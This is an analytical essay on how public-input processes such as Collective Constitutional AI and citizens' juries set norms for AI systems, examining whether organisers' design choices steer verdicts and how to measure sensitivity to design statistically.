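# Testing public-input results on AI norms for sensitivity to the design of the deliberation

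## How public input becomes a norm for an AI system

A public-input process is an organised way of collecting views from a sample of people to set or inform norms for AI systems. The norms concern how a system such as a chatbot should behave, including when it should refuse a request and whether it may take a side in a political dispute. The companies that build these systems usually write the norms themselves, but in recent years some of them, together with non-profit groups and universities, have asked members of the public what the norms should be.

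Some procedures are close to opinion surveys. Others are assemblies, in which a group of ordinary people, selected to resemble a population, receive information, discuss an issue and reach conclusions. A small assembly is often called a citizens' jury. The briefing is the written material and expert testimony that participants receive before or during discussion. Whatever the format, someone has to decide whom to invite, what to tell them, what to ask, and how much agreement is enough. A design choice is a decision of this sort that the organisers could reasonably have made differently. Critics charge that such choices let organisers steer the outcome, and nobody can judge that charge without knowing what the choices are. The organisers of Collective Constitutional AI, an early process, published their design choices in unusual detail.

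### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to help pick rules for a chatbot. They built on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on a written list of principles called a constitution. During training, a grader model compares two answers to a prompt and picks the one that fits a principle better, and the model in training learns from those picks. Anthropic's employees had compiled the 58 principles in Claude's constitution at the time. The experiment replaced these with principles from the public to see what kind of model would result. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure, and Anthropic's October 2023 blog post of the same name lists the judgement calls behind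 it, often with the options the team rejected.

Anthropic first used a survey company to recruit 1,002 adults meant to represent the US population by age, gender, income and geography. It also considered recruiting through social media advertisements, or starting from affinity groups such as Black in AI and letting members bring in others. A screen limited the sample to people who had talked about generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. In pilots without the screen, participants had submitted confused, off-topic text. The team could instead have admitted everyone and explained more. Huang and colleagues assumed that the screen would not overly bias the sample, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But having heard of ChatGPT is a much lower bar than the screen set, so the participants may have resembled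 the public in age and income while being much more interested in AI.

The organisers briefed participants with only a screen of instructions and some frequently asked questions. Participants learned that a team of AI researchers wanted rules for a new chatbot, and that by voting they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab". They heard no experts, saw no examples of how a chatbot behaves under different rules, and had no discussion with one another. Huang and colleagues suggest including such examples and discussion in later processes. The process was therefore not an assembly in the sense above, although the Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* places it among the organisation's "Alignment Assemblies".

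The voting took place on Polis, an open-source platform that governments, academics and media have used to map opinion in large groups. Participants vote "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure" on short statements and can add statements for others to vote on. To keep out duplicates and nonsense, the team required participants to cast 30 votes before adding a statement. The team had first built a prototype on a similar platform, All Our Ideas, but abandoned it at the last minute.

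Organisers enter seed statements before participants start to vote or add their own, so that the first participant has something to vote on. The team prepared 21, seven of them based on principles in Anthropic's existing constitution. Some were bland ("The AI should be as helpful to the user as possible") and some contentious ("The AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities"). In pilots without seed statements, people had been unsure what to propose, so the realistic alternative was a different set rather than none, as Anthropic acknowledges.

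Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that the seeds made a material difference, because the pool eventually grew to 275 statements and mainly the first few voters would have seen the seeds. Their appendix gives some reason to doubt this. Nine of the 21 seeds appear in the final constitution in nearly the same words, alone or merged with similar statements, and five of those nine derive from Anthropic's constitution. One is a principle about human rights to freedom, equality and fair treatment, which Anthropic gives as an example of the public's constitution resembling its own, although the organisers had supplied it. The two statements that illustrate conflict among the public, one favouring the common good over individual rights and the other favouring individual liberty over collective welfare, are also seeds. People might well have proposed the same rules unprompted, so the overlap does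 not prove that different seeds would have produced a different constitution. Testing that would have required a second group of participants with different seeds.

Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements alone, using criteria fixed in advance. It removed duplicates, hateful or nonsensical entries, and requests that training on principles could not satisfy, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". It reworded statements instead of deleting them where it could. This left 275 statements, about a quarter of the total. It would have been reasonable to have two moderators work separately and to check how often they agreed, and the team did use independent readers at later stages. Participants cast an average of 34 votes each, so a typical participant judged only about one in eight of the remaining statements.

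After the vote, the team removed invalid participants and sorted the rest into opinion groups. Polis's standard method places each person on a two-dimensional map based on their votes. It does this with principal components analysis, which compresses many answers into the few dimensions along which people differ most. A clustering algorithm called k-means then divides the map into groups of people who sit near one another. It found two groups, with 708 and 386 members in the raw data. The team decided not to group people by demographic data such as age or region, partly for privacy.

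The groups matter because of how the team measured agreement. For each statement $s$ they computed its group-aware consensus,

$$GAC(s) = \prod_{g \in G} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s),$$

which multiplies together, across all opinion groups $g$, the estimated probability that a random member of the group agrees with the statement. A statement that 90% of both groups accept scores 0.81. One that 95% of the first group and 50% of the second accept scores 0.475, however large the first group is. The purpose of the multiplication is to stop a big group from outvoting a small one. The plain alternative is the overall share of participants who agree.

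A statement is accepted only if its score reaches a consensus threshold. Here the threshold came out at 0.723, which with two groups means roughly 85% agreement in each. A statement with 80% support in both groups scored 0.64 and failed, even though *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a work of legal scholarship, describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority". If the algorithm had produced three groups, the same threshold would have required about 90% agreement in each.

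The cut-off of 0.723 came from matching the size of Anthropic's existing constitution, not from a view about how much agreement a norm needs. The team counted 95 distinct ideas in that constitution and took the public's statements from the top of the ranking until they too had 95 ideas. They did this because the training method was known to work with a document of about that density, and because equal size made the two constitutions easier to compare. Huang and colleagues grant that no "true" reference point existed. They could have chosen a different cut-off, or kept every statement and weighted it in training by its score. The choice could have mattered, because the median score was 0.70 and a cut-off there would have included half of all the statements.

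Next, three people independently merged overlapping statements and settled their differences by consensus. For example, they combined the seed statement "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" with two participants' statements about racism and discrimination to form a single principle. Merging kept an idea from gaining weight in training merely because many people had submitted it. But repetition may show how much people care, and Anthropic concedes that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have better preserved majority opinion. The team was not sure it had struck the right balance.

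Finally, the team turned each statement into an instruction to the grader model. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This replaced a rule with a comparison. Participants had voted that the AI should *never* provide information unless it is very confident, but the corresponding principle favours whichever of two answers is *least likely* to do so, even if both do. A fixed template, asking for the response most consistent with the public's unaltered statement, would have involved less editing, but the team preferred the style that had worked before. The result was a list of 75 principles, which Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) prints beside the company's own. By the team's count, about half of the public list's concepts overlapped with Anthropic's, and it put more stress on objectivity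 and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

Anthropic then trained two small models that differed only in their constitution. They did equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics, and the model with the public's constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. The team chose to use the same training prompts for both models, which Anthropic calls a likely mistake because some of the public's principles may have had no relevant prompts to act on. No one measured how closely the model followed a given principle, a gap that *C3AI* (2025), a paper on writing and evaluating constitutions, also points out. The experiment therefore had direct evidence that the public chose a norm, but not that the model followed it. Both models were for research. Claude itself ran on the constitution that employees had compiled, and Anthropic did not commit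 to changing that when it announced the results.

### Choices before and after the vote

Some of these choices take effect before people answer. The sample, the screen, the instructions, the platform and the seeds affect what participants think about and can say. Nobody can tell from the 2023 data how the same people would have voted after a fuller briefing. To find out, a researcher has to ask new people and, for a clean comparison, assign them at random to the different versions.

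Other choices apply to votes already cast: which participants to exclude, how to group them, which measure of agreement to use, where to set the threshold, and which statements to merge or rephrase. A researcher can vary most of these with only the votes and some computing time, but merging or rephrasing statements differently also takes human judgement. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project published the anonymised data and the code for others to re-analyse, and Huang and colleagues list sensitivity analyses of their methodological choices as future work. Re-analysis can only partly test the effects of moderation. If a moderator removes a statement while voting is open, later participants never see it, and re-analysis cannot supply the votes they would have cast.

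### Who asks the public now

Anthropic's experiment is now three years old, and the larger recent efforts look different. In *Collective alignment* (August 2025), OpenAI reported on public input to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, who did not read the Spec, ranked four candidate answers to each of at least five prompts and gave their reasons. A reasoning model ranked the same answers by the Spec's rules and agreed with the participants about 80% of the time. OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed amendments, and its internal review accepted some, deferred others and set aside the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. The company promised to include the accepted changes in the next release. It did not check the final proposals with the participants, and it acknowledges that its choice of prompts shaped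 the feedback. In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI said it was still investing in mechanisms of this kind.

The Collective Intelligence Project later founded Global Dialogues, a series of online deliberations held every two months with people from more than 70 countries. The organisation's review of 2025, *Democracy and AI*, counts six dialogues and over 10,000 participants that year, whereas an event notice, *Social Impact Evaluations of Frontier AI Models with Faisal Lalani*, gives more than 6,000 for the report on the series. Zarinah Agnew, the organisation's research director, describes using the answers as a reference for evaluating models. The organisation reports that Meta and Cohere, among others, have used the findings to test assumptions and shape evaluations, but its report is not a commitment by either company.

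Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab comes closest to running assemblies. Its Industry-Wide Forum of November 2025 brought together 503 people from the United States and India to consider AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Six companies took part: Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. According to the lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants received briefing materials that outside academics and civil-society groups had vetted for balance, questioned experts and talked in small groups. They favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones, but grew more open to those if users had to approve an action before it became final. The lab announced another forum for 2026 with more companies. Cohere's chief AI officer said the results underscored the importance of areas the company was already working on. Meta's *2025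 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) presents public consultation as a way to understand what people expect from the technology. Neither company promised in its statement to adopt any of the findings.

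## The steering objection, premise by premise

A company that cites public input in support of a norm relies on the idea that the public, and not the company, arrived at it. The steering objection is the claim that a result lacks public authority because unauthorised choices by the organisers determined it. Its target is the verdict of a process, which is the conclusion that someone draws from it, for example that the public accepts a proposed norm. Written out as an argument, the objection has four premises:

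1. With another reasonable design, the verdict would have been different.
2. The organisers chose the design.
3. The people bound by the verdict neither authorised that choice nor received a justification for it.
4. A verdict that depends on such a choice does not carry the public's authority.

Anyone who accepts all four premises has to conclude that the verdict lacks the public's authority. It is hard to show that another design would have changed the verdict, because most organisers run only one. Researchers can test this by giving randomly chosen people different versions of a question, by recounting the same votes under other rules, or by running several assemblies on one issue. Without such a test, people tend to argue from their suspicions, as they did over a citizens' jury in South Australia.

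### The South Australian nuclear jury

In 2016 South Australia considered storing other countries' high-level nuclear waste. A royal commission, a formal public inquiry, had suggested this, and the state's premier, Jay Weatherill, wanted the public to deliberate on it before the government decided. The newDemocracy Foundation, a non-partisan research organisation, designed two citizens' juries, and the company democracyCo ran them. The first jury, of 52 people, read the commission's report and identified the issues the state should discuss. The second had 328 members according to *Learnings from South Australia's Nuclear Fuel Cycle Jury* (Carson, 2017) and about 350 according to other accounts. It met for six days over three weekends. *Reclaiming the normative power of law* (2025) reports that the second jury heard more than 100 experts and then concluded that the proposal should not go ahead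 under any circumstances.

Some jurors thought the organisers wanted the opposite answer. According to InDaily's *Nuclear jurors question witness selection process* (2016), each juror had five stickers to mark the experts they wanted to hear, and democracyCo invited further witnesses after this vote. Juror Joanne Waters said the company had asked to "even up the witness ratio". Brett Aylen, an architect on the jury, felt "a little bit manipulated". Emma Lawson, the company's chief executive, said instead that she had added three witnesses because jurors had asked to learn about matters such as the economic modelling and the health effects of radiation but had not picked anyone who could explain them. Another juror, Diana Mieglich, was comfortable with the additions, although she thought the process might have "a slight bias" towards storage.

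Three witnesses among more than 100 are weak evidence of a push. Carson's account is stronger evidence, because she was the foundation's research director and had reason to defend the process. She writes that the government agency used much of its publicity to promote an answer instead of asking a question. She also says that incoming jurors felt the government "was pushing something onto them", and that the material made the charge of a predetermined outcome "plausible". InDaily's *REVEALED* (2016) reports that the advisory board overseeing the consultation found the wider campaign unbiased but criticised the jury's size and the handling of witnesses. Equality-by-Lot's *Testimonies of bias by members of the 2016 SA Nuclear Waste Jury* quotes a self-described juror who recalled that "the more they pushed, the more the jury became suspicious", but this is a single comment under a pseudonym,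 as Iain Walker, the foundation's executive director, objected in the replies.

Someone attempts to steer a deliberation when they choose its design to get a particular verdict, and they succeed if the design moves the verdict that way. If anyone tried to steer this jury towards "yes", they failed. Walker told InDaily that people who had spoken of "manufacturing consent" should now "eat their words", and Carson concludes that the outcomes of the foundation's processes are "beyond the control of government".

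But a verdict can depend on the design even when the organiser fails to control it. Suspicion of a push may have helped the "no" side. Recruitment may have helped it too. Haydon Manning, a political scientist who appeared as an expert witness, hypothesised in InDaily's *Inside the ‘chaos’ and ‘bias’ of the citizens’ jury* (2016) that people who loathed all things nuclear were more willing to give up three weekends. Carson, however, considers the recruitment remarkably free of bias.

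The jury's size may also have mattered. Carson describes a faction whose members put red dots on their name tags to signal "no", and the foundation noted about 30 comments from jurors who felt intimidated. Walker argues in his replies on Equality-by-Lot that one or two committed opponents have to moderate their behaviour in a group of 30 to 45, whereas in a group of 350 they found ten or twelve allies. Carson thinks the foundation should have run seven local juries of 40 to 50 people and brought them together only for the last few days. Nobody knows whether that would have changed the verdict. If it would have, the "no" depended on a design choice made by organisers whom critics had accused of wanting a "yes".

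### Agendas, reasons and intentions

Every process needs a question, and whoever picks it sets an agenda, so agenda-setting alone cannot discredit a verdict. It is harder to say when agenda-setting becomes steering, but a dispute about the Habermas Machine helps clarify this. The machine is an AI mediator that Google DeepMind built to find common ground in small groups. Members privately write their opinions on a question. A language model drafts several group statements, and another model predicts how each member would rank them. Members then rank the most promising drafts, criticise the winner in writing, and rank a revised set.

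Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation* (2025), objects to how DeepMind's researchers chose the questions for their experiments. The researchers wrote some examples, had a language model generate more, and removed those likely to provoke extreme or offensive comments. He thinks this conflicts with the political scientist Robert Dahl's criterion that the members of a democratic association must control its agenda. He notes that the researchers thought of asking whether horoscopes are good for people but not, for example, about regulating large technology companies. He also criticises a question about whether to "further increase taxes for corporations", because "further" can imply that these taxes have already risen a lot.

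If nobody asks about technology companies, participants reach no verdict on them, but their verdict on taxes doesn't change. The loaded word "further" could change it. Agenda-setting becomes steering when it alters the verdict on something that participants do consider. Omitting a question does harm later, if the organisers present the answers as a list of the public's priorities. Palomo Hernández grants that generating questions is not strictly part of the machine, and that a group could use the machine on its own question.

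He also criticises the machine's goal. The procedure always ends with a group statement, so it cannot end with a finding that participants' positions are irreconcilable. Even a deeply divided group comes away with a text that looks like common ground. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) point out in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that the same machine could have described where people disagree, so requiring agreement is a design choice, and it directly affects the verdict. Other choices may matter less. For an earlier version of the machine, DeepMind's researchers argued that the results would be similar whether it maximised the group's average agreement or the agreement of its most dissenting member. Palomo Hernández worked from the company's published papers and did not observe the tool in use, so he identifies design choices but does not measure their effects.

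Persuading people with relevant reasons is not steering. An assembly exists to give people reasons, and a juror who changes her mind after a physicist explains radiation doses has learned something. She can question the physicist, check the claim and reject it, which she cannot do with a loaded word she doesn't notice. A fellow juror who presses a red dot on her gives her no reason at all. But organisers can also steer with good reasons by choosing which ones participants hear, because a list of witnesses can favour one side even when every witness is honest and relevant.

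The political scientist James Fishkin devised deliberative polls to find out what the public would think if it had a better opportunity to consider an issue. Revel and Pénigaud stress that a poll's result describes a hypothetical public, since most people never go through the process. There may be more than one such public, because a "better opportunity" can include many different sets of information.

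The steering objection also does not depend on what the organisers intended. *Choosing Expert Speakers* (Carson and Schecter, 2017) describes a 1999 Australian conference at which members of the public considered genetically modified organisms in food. A committee of specialists chose the witnesses and did not think of inviting an ethicist. The participants noticed and asked for one. If they had not noticed, and an ethicist could have changed their conclusions, the verdict would have depended on an oversight. Bad intent matters for blame and gives people a reason to look for further bias, but meaning well does not give organisers the authority to make a choice. In a related argument about DeepMind, Palomo Hernández says that citizens should not have to rely on the good faith of a technology company's designers.

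### Who chose, and with whose agreement

The organisers usually did choose the design, although they may be several bodies. In South Australia a government agency produced the publicity, the foundation designed the juries and democracyCo handled the witnesses. The advisory board was responsible for fairness but said it had no part in choosing the method or the contractors. Carson complains that the foundation lacked the final say and that there were "too many layers of responsibility". This makes it harder to find out who made a given choice, but it does not mean that the public made it.

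Organisers can let participants make some of the choices. The first South Australian jury picked the issues, the second voted on witnesses, and participants in Anthropic's process could add statements. Critics cannot blame the organisers for what participants decided freely. But Carson and Schecter warn that participants may ask for celebrities, or for experts who will confirm what they already believe, and that early in a process they "don't know what they don't know". A jury's choice of witnesses can affect the verdict as much as an organiser's can. A few hundred participants are also only a small part of the public they deliberate for.

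The rest of the public can authorise a design only indirectly. South Australians had at least elected the government that commissioned the jury, whereas chatbot users did not elect the company that makes the chatbot. Another way to authorise a design is a final vote. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) describes an online process by Konya and colleagues in which the facilitators selected an initial slate of policies and chose the experts who refined it. Participants then gave reasons for and against the policies, and in the last phase the public could vote on each policy and on the whole slate. OpenAI, by contrast, did not check its final proposals with its participants. But a final vote only lets people reject what the facilitators put forward, not approve a policy that the facilitators left out.

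Organisers have to do less to justify a choice than to have it authorised. Aylen told InDaily that the extra witnesses would have been more acceptable if democracyCo had announced in advance that it might add some. If organisers publish a rule and their reasons for it beforehand, people can contest it before it affects the verdict. It is harder to say whether an explanation given afterwards can serve the same purpose.

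The authority a verdict needs also depends on how the organisers use it. Anthropic's 2023 experiment changed only research models, so the norms participants chose did not affect users of Claude. A company that treats public input as one consideration among several takes responsibility for its own decision. The steering objection applies fully to a company that adopts a norm and says the public decided it.

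### Leaving a witness out

Suppose a company convenes an assembly on whether a chatbot should mention animal suffering when a user asks for advice on buying meat. The organisers invite a witness to speak for animals, and the assembly decides that the chatbot should mention it. A critic can say that the verdict would have been different without the witness, that the organisers chose the witness, and that users never agreed to the choice. If the organisers instead invite no such witness and the assembly decides the other way, another critic can make the same complaint, because the organisers also chose to leave the witness out. The same applies to a witness who speaks for future people in an assembly about their interests.

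People complain more readily about additions than about omissions. Jurors in South Australia objected to the three extra witnesses, although Mieglich also saw gaps in the evidence, such as on constitutional law. When a commenter on Equality-by-Lot proposed filling half of a jury with supporters of a plan and half with opponents, Walker replied that people would call this "a stack and a manipulation". The influence of an addition is easier to detect because an extra witness is named on the programme, whereas an omission goes unnoticed until someone thinks of what is missing. This visibility does not make the influence larger.

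Some arguments support treating omission as the default. The list of possible witnesses has no natural end, so organisers have to leave most of them out. Adding witnesses only on request would also give organisers fewer chances to show favouritism, and participants can ask for what they lack, as they did at the 1999 conference. But this safeguard is weakest for animals and future people. Interest groups can speak up for themselves, as in South Australia, where the Conservation Council and Business SA both had representatives in the group that advised democracyCo on witnesses. Animals and future people cannot join such a group or object to being left out, so they depend on someone else to think of them.

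An assembly is briefed so that its members can form an informed opinion, whereas a survey would be enough to measure uninformed opinion. A defender of omission could also argue that an assembly without such a witness stays closer to the public, most of whom have never heard one, but the same argument would justify leaving out a radiation physicist.

Inclusion is not neutral either. Palomo Hernández appeals to the all-affected principle, under which a deliberation should include everyone its decision affects. Many decisions affect animals and future people, so the principle gives some reason to have someone speak for them. But they cannot choose a representative or correct one who gets their interests wrong. A witness from an animal-welfare charity presents the charity's view of what animals need, and a livestock farmer may present a different one.

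Leaving a witness out should therefore not be the default just because it involves doing nothing. An organiser who leaves out a witness for animals should be able to give a reason, such as that the norm has no bearing on them, just as an organiser who invites one should. Carson and Schecter want organisers to choose the categories of speaker before the names and to find a contrary view for each speaker, though they say how to do this is unresolved. Balance can also fail when a witness drops out. In 2000, speakers from the drinks and packaging industries withdrew at the last minute from addressing a jury on container deposits. The organisers told the supporters of deposits not to come either and gave the jurors a library of written information. This treated the two sides equally, but the jurors could not question either in person.

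### If the public has no settled will

The word "steering" suggests that the public wanted one thing and the organisers made it appear to want another. A defender of the organisers can reply that no settled public will exists before a design elicits it, so there was nothing to distort. Revel and Pénigaud defend the view behind this reply. What people say they want depends on the alternatives they see and on whether they vote in public or in secret. Political theorists disagree about what a general will would be. Even if everyone's preferences were fixed, different ways of counting them could produce different winners.

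Their example has seven voters who rank three options. Four voters prefer $a$ to $b$ to $c$, two prefer $b$ to $c$ to $a$, and one prefers $c$ to $b$ to $a$. Under plurality rule the option with the most first places wins, which is $a$ with four. The Borda count instead gives an option two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for a last place:

$$
\begin{aligned}
a &= 4 \times 2 = 8\\
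b &= (4 \times 1) + (2 \times 2) + (1 \times 1) = 9\\
c &= (2 \times 1) + (1 \times 2) = 4
\end{aligned}
$$

Now $b$ wins. Plurality rewards $a$ for being the first choice of four of the seven, and the Borda count penalizes it for being the last choice of the other three. Both rules are defensible, and the ballots do not determine which one to use.

However, $c$ comes last under both rules, so an organiser who announced that the voters favoured $c$ would be misrepresenting them. Revel and Pénigaud also limit what counts as an acceptable account of public opinion. Such an account, which they call a "reasonable representation", can be mistaken but has to respond to real changes in what people prefer. A design that would yield the same verdict whatever the participants thought fails this test.

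The objection also holds in the contest between $a$ and $b$, where the ballots leave the winner in doubt. Suppose an official reads the ballots before picking the counting rule. Neither result would misrepresent the voters, but the official would have picked the winner. The seven voters could fairly complain that one person had decided a matter that belonged to all of them. Their complaint assumes only that people are entitled to a say in how their separate views become a common decision, not that the group already had a will of its own.

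The reply also makes it harder to claim a public mandate, because if no public will existed before the process, the organisers cannot say they discovered what the public wants. Revel and Pénigaud accept this consequence. They compare the results of AI-assisted processes to compasses, which help people find a direction, and warn against using them to make binding decisions. Lazar and Manuali likewise want to keep language models out of formal democratic decisions, although they think the models can help people inform themselves and hold leaders to account.

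Elections also depend on procedures, yet they bind people. Revel and Pénigaud say this is partly because voters understand the rules and have equal votes. They add that citizens can contest decisions later, citing the philosopher Cristina Lafont. A company could similarly try to base its authority on the fairness of its procedure instead of how accurately it reads public opinion. It would then need to show that the people bound by the norm had accepted the procedure, or at least had been able to contest it, which critics of steering deny.

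A company can avoid the problem by treating the verdict as advice, but this gives it a different kind of control. *Reclaiming the normative power of law* recounts that after the South Australian jury reported, Weatherill neither adopted nor rejected its recommendations and called for broader community engagement. Revel and Pénigaud warn that decision-makers may use collective judgements to rationalise political outcomes after the fact. An organiser who may treat any verdict as advice can follow the ones it likes and commission another process when it dislikes the result.

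## What counts as sensitivity to design

The steering objection begins with the claim that another reasonable design would have produced a different verdict. To test that claim, researchers need to know what counts as a difference due to the design. Design sensitivity is the extent to which a result changes when a design choice changes but the population and the norm stay the same. The result may be a number, such as the share of people who support a norm, or the verdict drawn from that number.

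Suppose a company asks the public whether AI models should weigh the interests of future people when advising on policy. Let $p_A$ be the share of the population that would support this norm if everyone went through deliberation design A, and $p_B$ the share if everyone went through design B. The sensitivity of support to the choice between A and B is $p_A - p_B$. No process includes everyone, so researchers estimate this difference by randomly assigning people from one population to the two designs and comparing their answers.

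Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) use a similar approach for social science research in *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*. They trace conflicting results on the same hypothesis to differences in the population, the study design or the analysis, and isolate each source by varying it while holding the other two fixed. In a public-input process, the organisers also choose the analysis, including the rule for counting votes, so the analysis counts as a design choice.

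A test of sensitivity to design must keep fixed the population whose views the result is meant to represent. If a company wants the views of American adults, recruiting them by post instead of through social media is a change of design. Asking Indians instead changes the population, so a different answer may only mean that Indians and Americans disagree.

### Replicate variation

Two samples rarely agree exactly, even if they answer the same question after the same briefing. Replicate variation is the difference between results when the same design is run with different participants. It can easily change a verdict when opinion is close to the threshold. If exactly half of a population supports a norm, two random samples of 500 will fall on opposite sides of 50% about half the time. If true support is 53%, this will still happen about one time in six.

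Researchers can test for replicate variation by repeating a process under one design and seeing how much the results vary. A difference between the results of two designs is evidence of design sensitivity only if it is larger than the differences that repetition alone tends to produce. In a survey, people answer separately, so a formula gives a good estimate of this variation without any repetition. Members of an assembly influence one another, so researchers need to run several assemblies under the same design to estimate it.

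### Learning

If support for a norm rises from 40% to 60% after a briefing, the participants may have learned something true and relevant. The rise does not measure design sensitivity, because it does not show how they would have responded to a different briefing.

When separate groups receive different briefings, it is harder to tell whether a fact or something else, such as the tone of a briefing or the order of its arguments, caused a difference in their views. Suppose only the first group's briefing says that some nuclear waste stays dangerous for thousands of years, and that group is more willing to have AI models weigh the interests of future people. Researchers can test whether the fact explains the gap by giving a third group the second briefing with the fact added. If the third group's support matches the first group's, the fact made the difference. If it matches the second group's,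 something else did.

Even if the fact made the difference, the verdict may still depend on a design choice. If no competent organiser would have left the fact out, the shorter briefing was defective, and the gap between the verdicts shows only what people learn from a proper briefing. If the organisers had room for only a few facts and could defend either selection, the verdict does depend on their selection, because even people who reason well can reach different conclusions when they hear different things. Druckman (2001) concluded from the evidence on framing, the effect of how a speaker presents an issue, that citizens mostly use frames "in a competent and well-reasoned manner".

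Someone has to decide which alternative designs are reasonable. For choices in data analysis, Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, distinguish between options that are equivalent, options that are not equally justified, and options about which researchers are uncertain. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, expect uncertainty to be common. They also warn that researchers may call options equivalent or not depending on which results they like. An organiser could similarly dismiss one version of a briefing as defective because its results are unwelcome, so it is safer to classify the versions before anyone sees the results.

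### A changed question

A company might ask one group whether AI models should weigh the interests of future people, and another whether AI models should give those interests *the same weight* as the interests of people alive today. These are different questions, not two wordings of one, because someone can consistently say yes to the first and no to the second. Lower support for the second would not mean that the public's view of the first was unstable.

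A question has changed if an informed person who saw both versions side by side could accept one and reject the other without contradicting herself. Organisers could ask a separate group to judge this instead of relying on their own opinion.

Pooling results that answer different questions exaggerates sensitivity to design. Rohrer and colleagues describe this problem in multiverse analysis, in which researchers analyse the same data under every reasonable combination of processing choices. They see no reason to expect different questions to have the same answer. They cite a project in which many teams analysed one dataset, and the results varied much less once critics kept only the analyses that plausibly addressed the same question.

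However, companies can report results so vaguely that readers can't tell which question was asked. A company could announce that "the public wants AI to consider future generations" after asking either of the two questions above. Rohrer and colleagues think it can be sensible to compare different questions when the aim is to criticise a study, as long as researchers might plausibly have asked any of them. A critic of the company could make the same comparison. If only one question would have supported the announcement, then the announcement depends on which question the company asked, even if the answer to each question is stable.

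### When the wording gives a hint

Some differences are hard to classify. In *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, Brugman (2025) distinguishes frames that present the same information in logically equivalent ways from frames that stress different aspects of an issue, such as its moral or economic consequences. Equivalent frames seem to offer the cleanest test of design sensitivity, because the facts and the question stay the same. Suppose one group reads in its briefing that two-thirds of an earlier assembly supported weighing the interests of future people, and another group reads that one-third did not. If the first group is more supportive, the wording seems to be the only possible explanation.

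But participants may infer something from the wording because, as Brugman notes, a speaker's choice between such frames can reveal whether the speaker favours the policy. In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (2006), Sher and McKenzie call two frames information-equivalent only if listeners can infer nothing relevant to their own choice from which frame the speaker uses. A participant who trusts the organisers and thinks they favour the norm may treat the organisers' view as a reason to support it, which resembles learning. In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (2025), McKenzie, Sher and colleagues report that people often do not consider it unreasonable to respond differently to different frames, and that hearing arguments for and against consistency had little effect on their views.

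In a randomised experiment the hint is misleading, because chance picked the wording. In an ordinary process it may be accurate, but then participants are partly deferring to the organisers, when the process was meant to collect participants' own views. Because the organisers could reasonably have used the other wording in both cases, the gap is best counted as design sensitivity, even though the participants may have done nothing wrong. Researchers could check how much the hint matters by telling some participants that the wording was chosen at random and seeing whether the gap shrinks.

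### Measuring sensitivity between two designs

All the numbers in this example are invented. A company randomly assigns 1,000 people to two versions of a briefing, 500 to each, and asks them whether AI models should weigh the interests of future people when advising on policy. It will accept the norm if more than 50% support it. Support is 58% under version A and 47% under version B, a difference of 11 percentage points.

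The standard error of this difference shows how much it would typically vary by chance if the company repeated the experiment with new people:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n_A} + \frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n_B}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.58 \times 0.42}{500} + \frac{0.47 \times 0.53}{500}} \approx 0.031$$

Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares in the two samples, and $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the sample sizes. Extending 1.96 standard errors either side of 11 points gives a 95% interval of about 5 to 17 points. If the company repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true difference. The interval excludes zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Rohrer and colleagues note that the usual formula for the standard error of a proportion understates uncertainty because it ignores problems such as dropout and misunderstood questions, but they consider it a useful baseline.

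The company can also check whether the verdict flips. Here it does, because the norm passes under A and fails under B. But a large difference does not always flip the verdict, and a small one sometimes does, as other invented results for the same experiment show:

| Support under A | Support under B | Difference (95% interval), in points | Does the verdict flip at 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 47% | 11 (5 to 17) | Yes |
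| 58% | 52% | 6 (0 to 12) | No |
| 70% | 55% | 15 (9 to 21) | No |
| 51% | 49% | 2 (−4 to 8) | Yes |

The largest difference, 15 points, leaves the verdict unchanged because both versions have majority support. The smallest, 2 points, changes it, although two samples under the same design could easily differ by that much. Whether the verdict changes depends on where support lies relative to the threshold as well as on how far it moves. With a threshold of 60%, the norm in the first row would fail under both versions, so the 11-point difference would not affect the verdict.

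The evidence that support differs between designs can also be stronger than the evidence that the verdict flips. In the first row, support under B is only 3 points below the threshold. If exactly half the population would support the norm under B, support in a sample of 500 would still be 47% or lower about one time in eleven. The company can be fairly confident that the choice of briefing affected support, but less confident that it would change the verdict if the whole population took part.

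The interval in the last row allows for a difference of 8 points, which could matter a great deal, so that row does not show that the briefing has no effect either. To claim that support is insensitive to a choice, a company should say beforehand how large a difference would matter and then show that the whole interval falls short of it.

### Measuring sensitivity across many designs

With more than two designs, researchers can report the share that yield a given verdict. If a norm passes under six of eight designs, the share is 75%. The share depends on which designs the researchers include. Adding four near-copies of a design under which the norm passes would raise it to ten of twelve, or 83%. Rohrer and colleagues discuss the mistake of reading such a share as a probability, here a 75% chance that the public supports the norm, as the "illusion of probability".

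Including poorly justified versions also distorts the share of combinations that yield a given verdict. Del Giudice and Gangestad consider five decisions with two options each, which give 32 combinations. If one option is better justified in every decision, only one combination, about 3%, uses the better option throughout. The share would then mostly reflect poorly justified designs.

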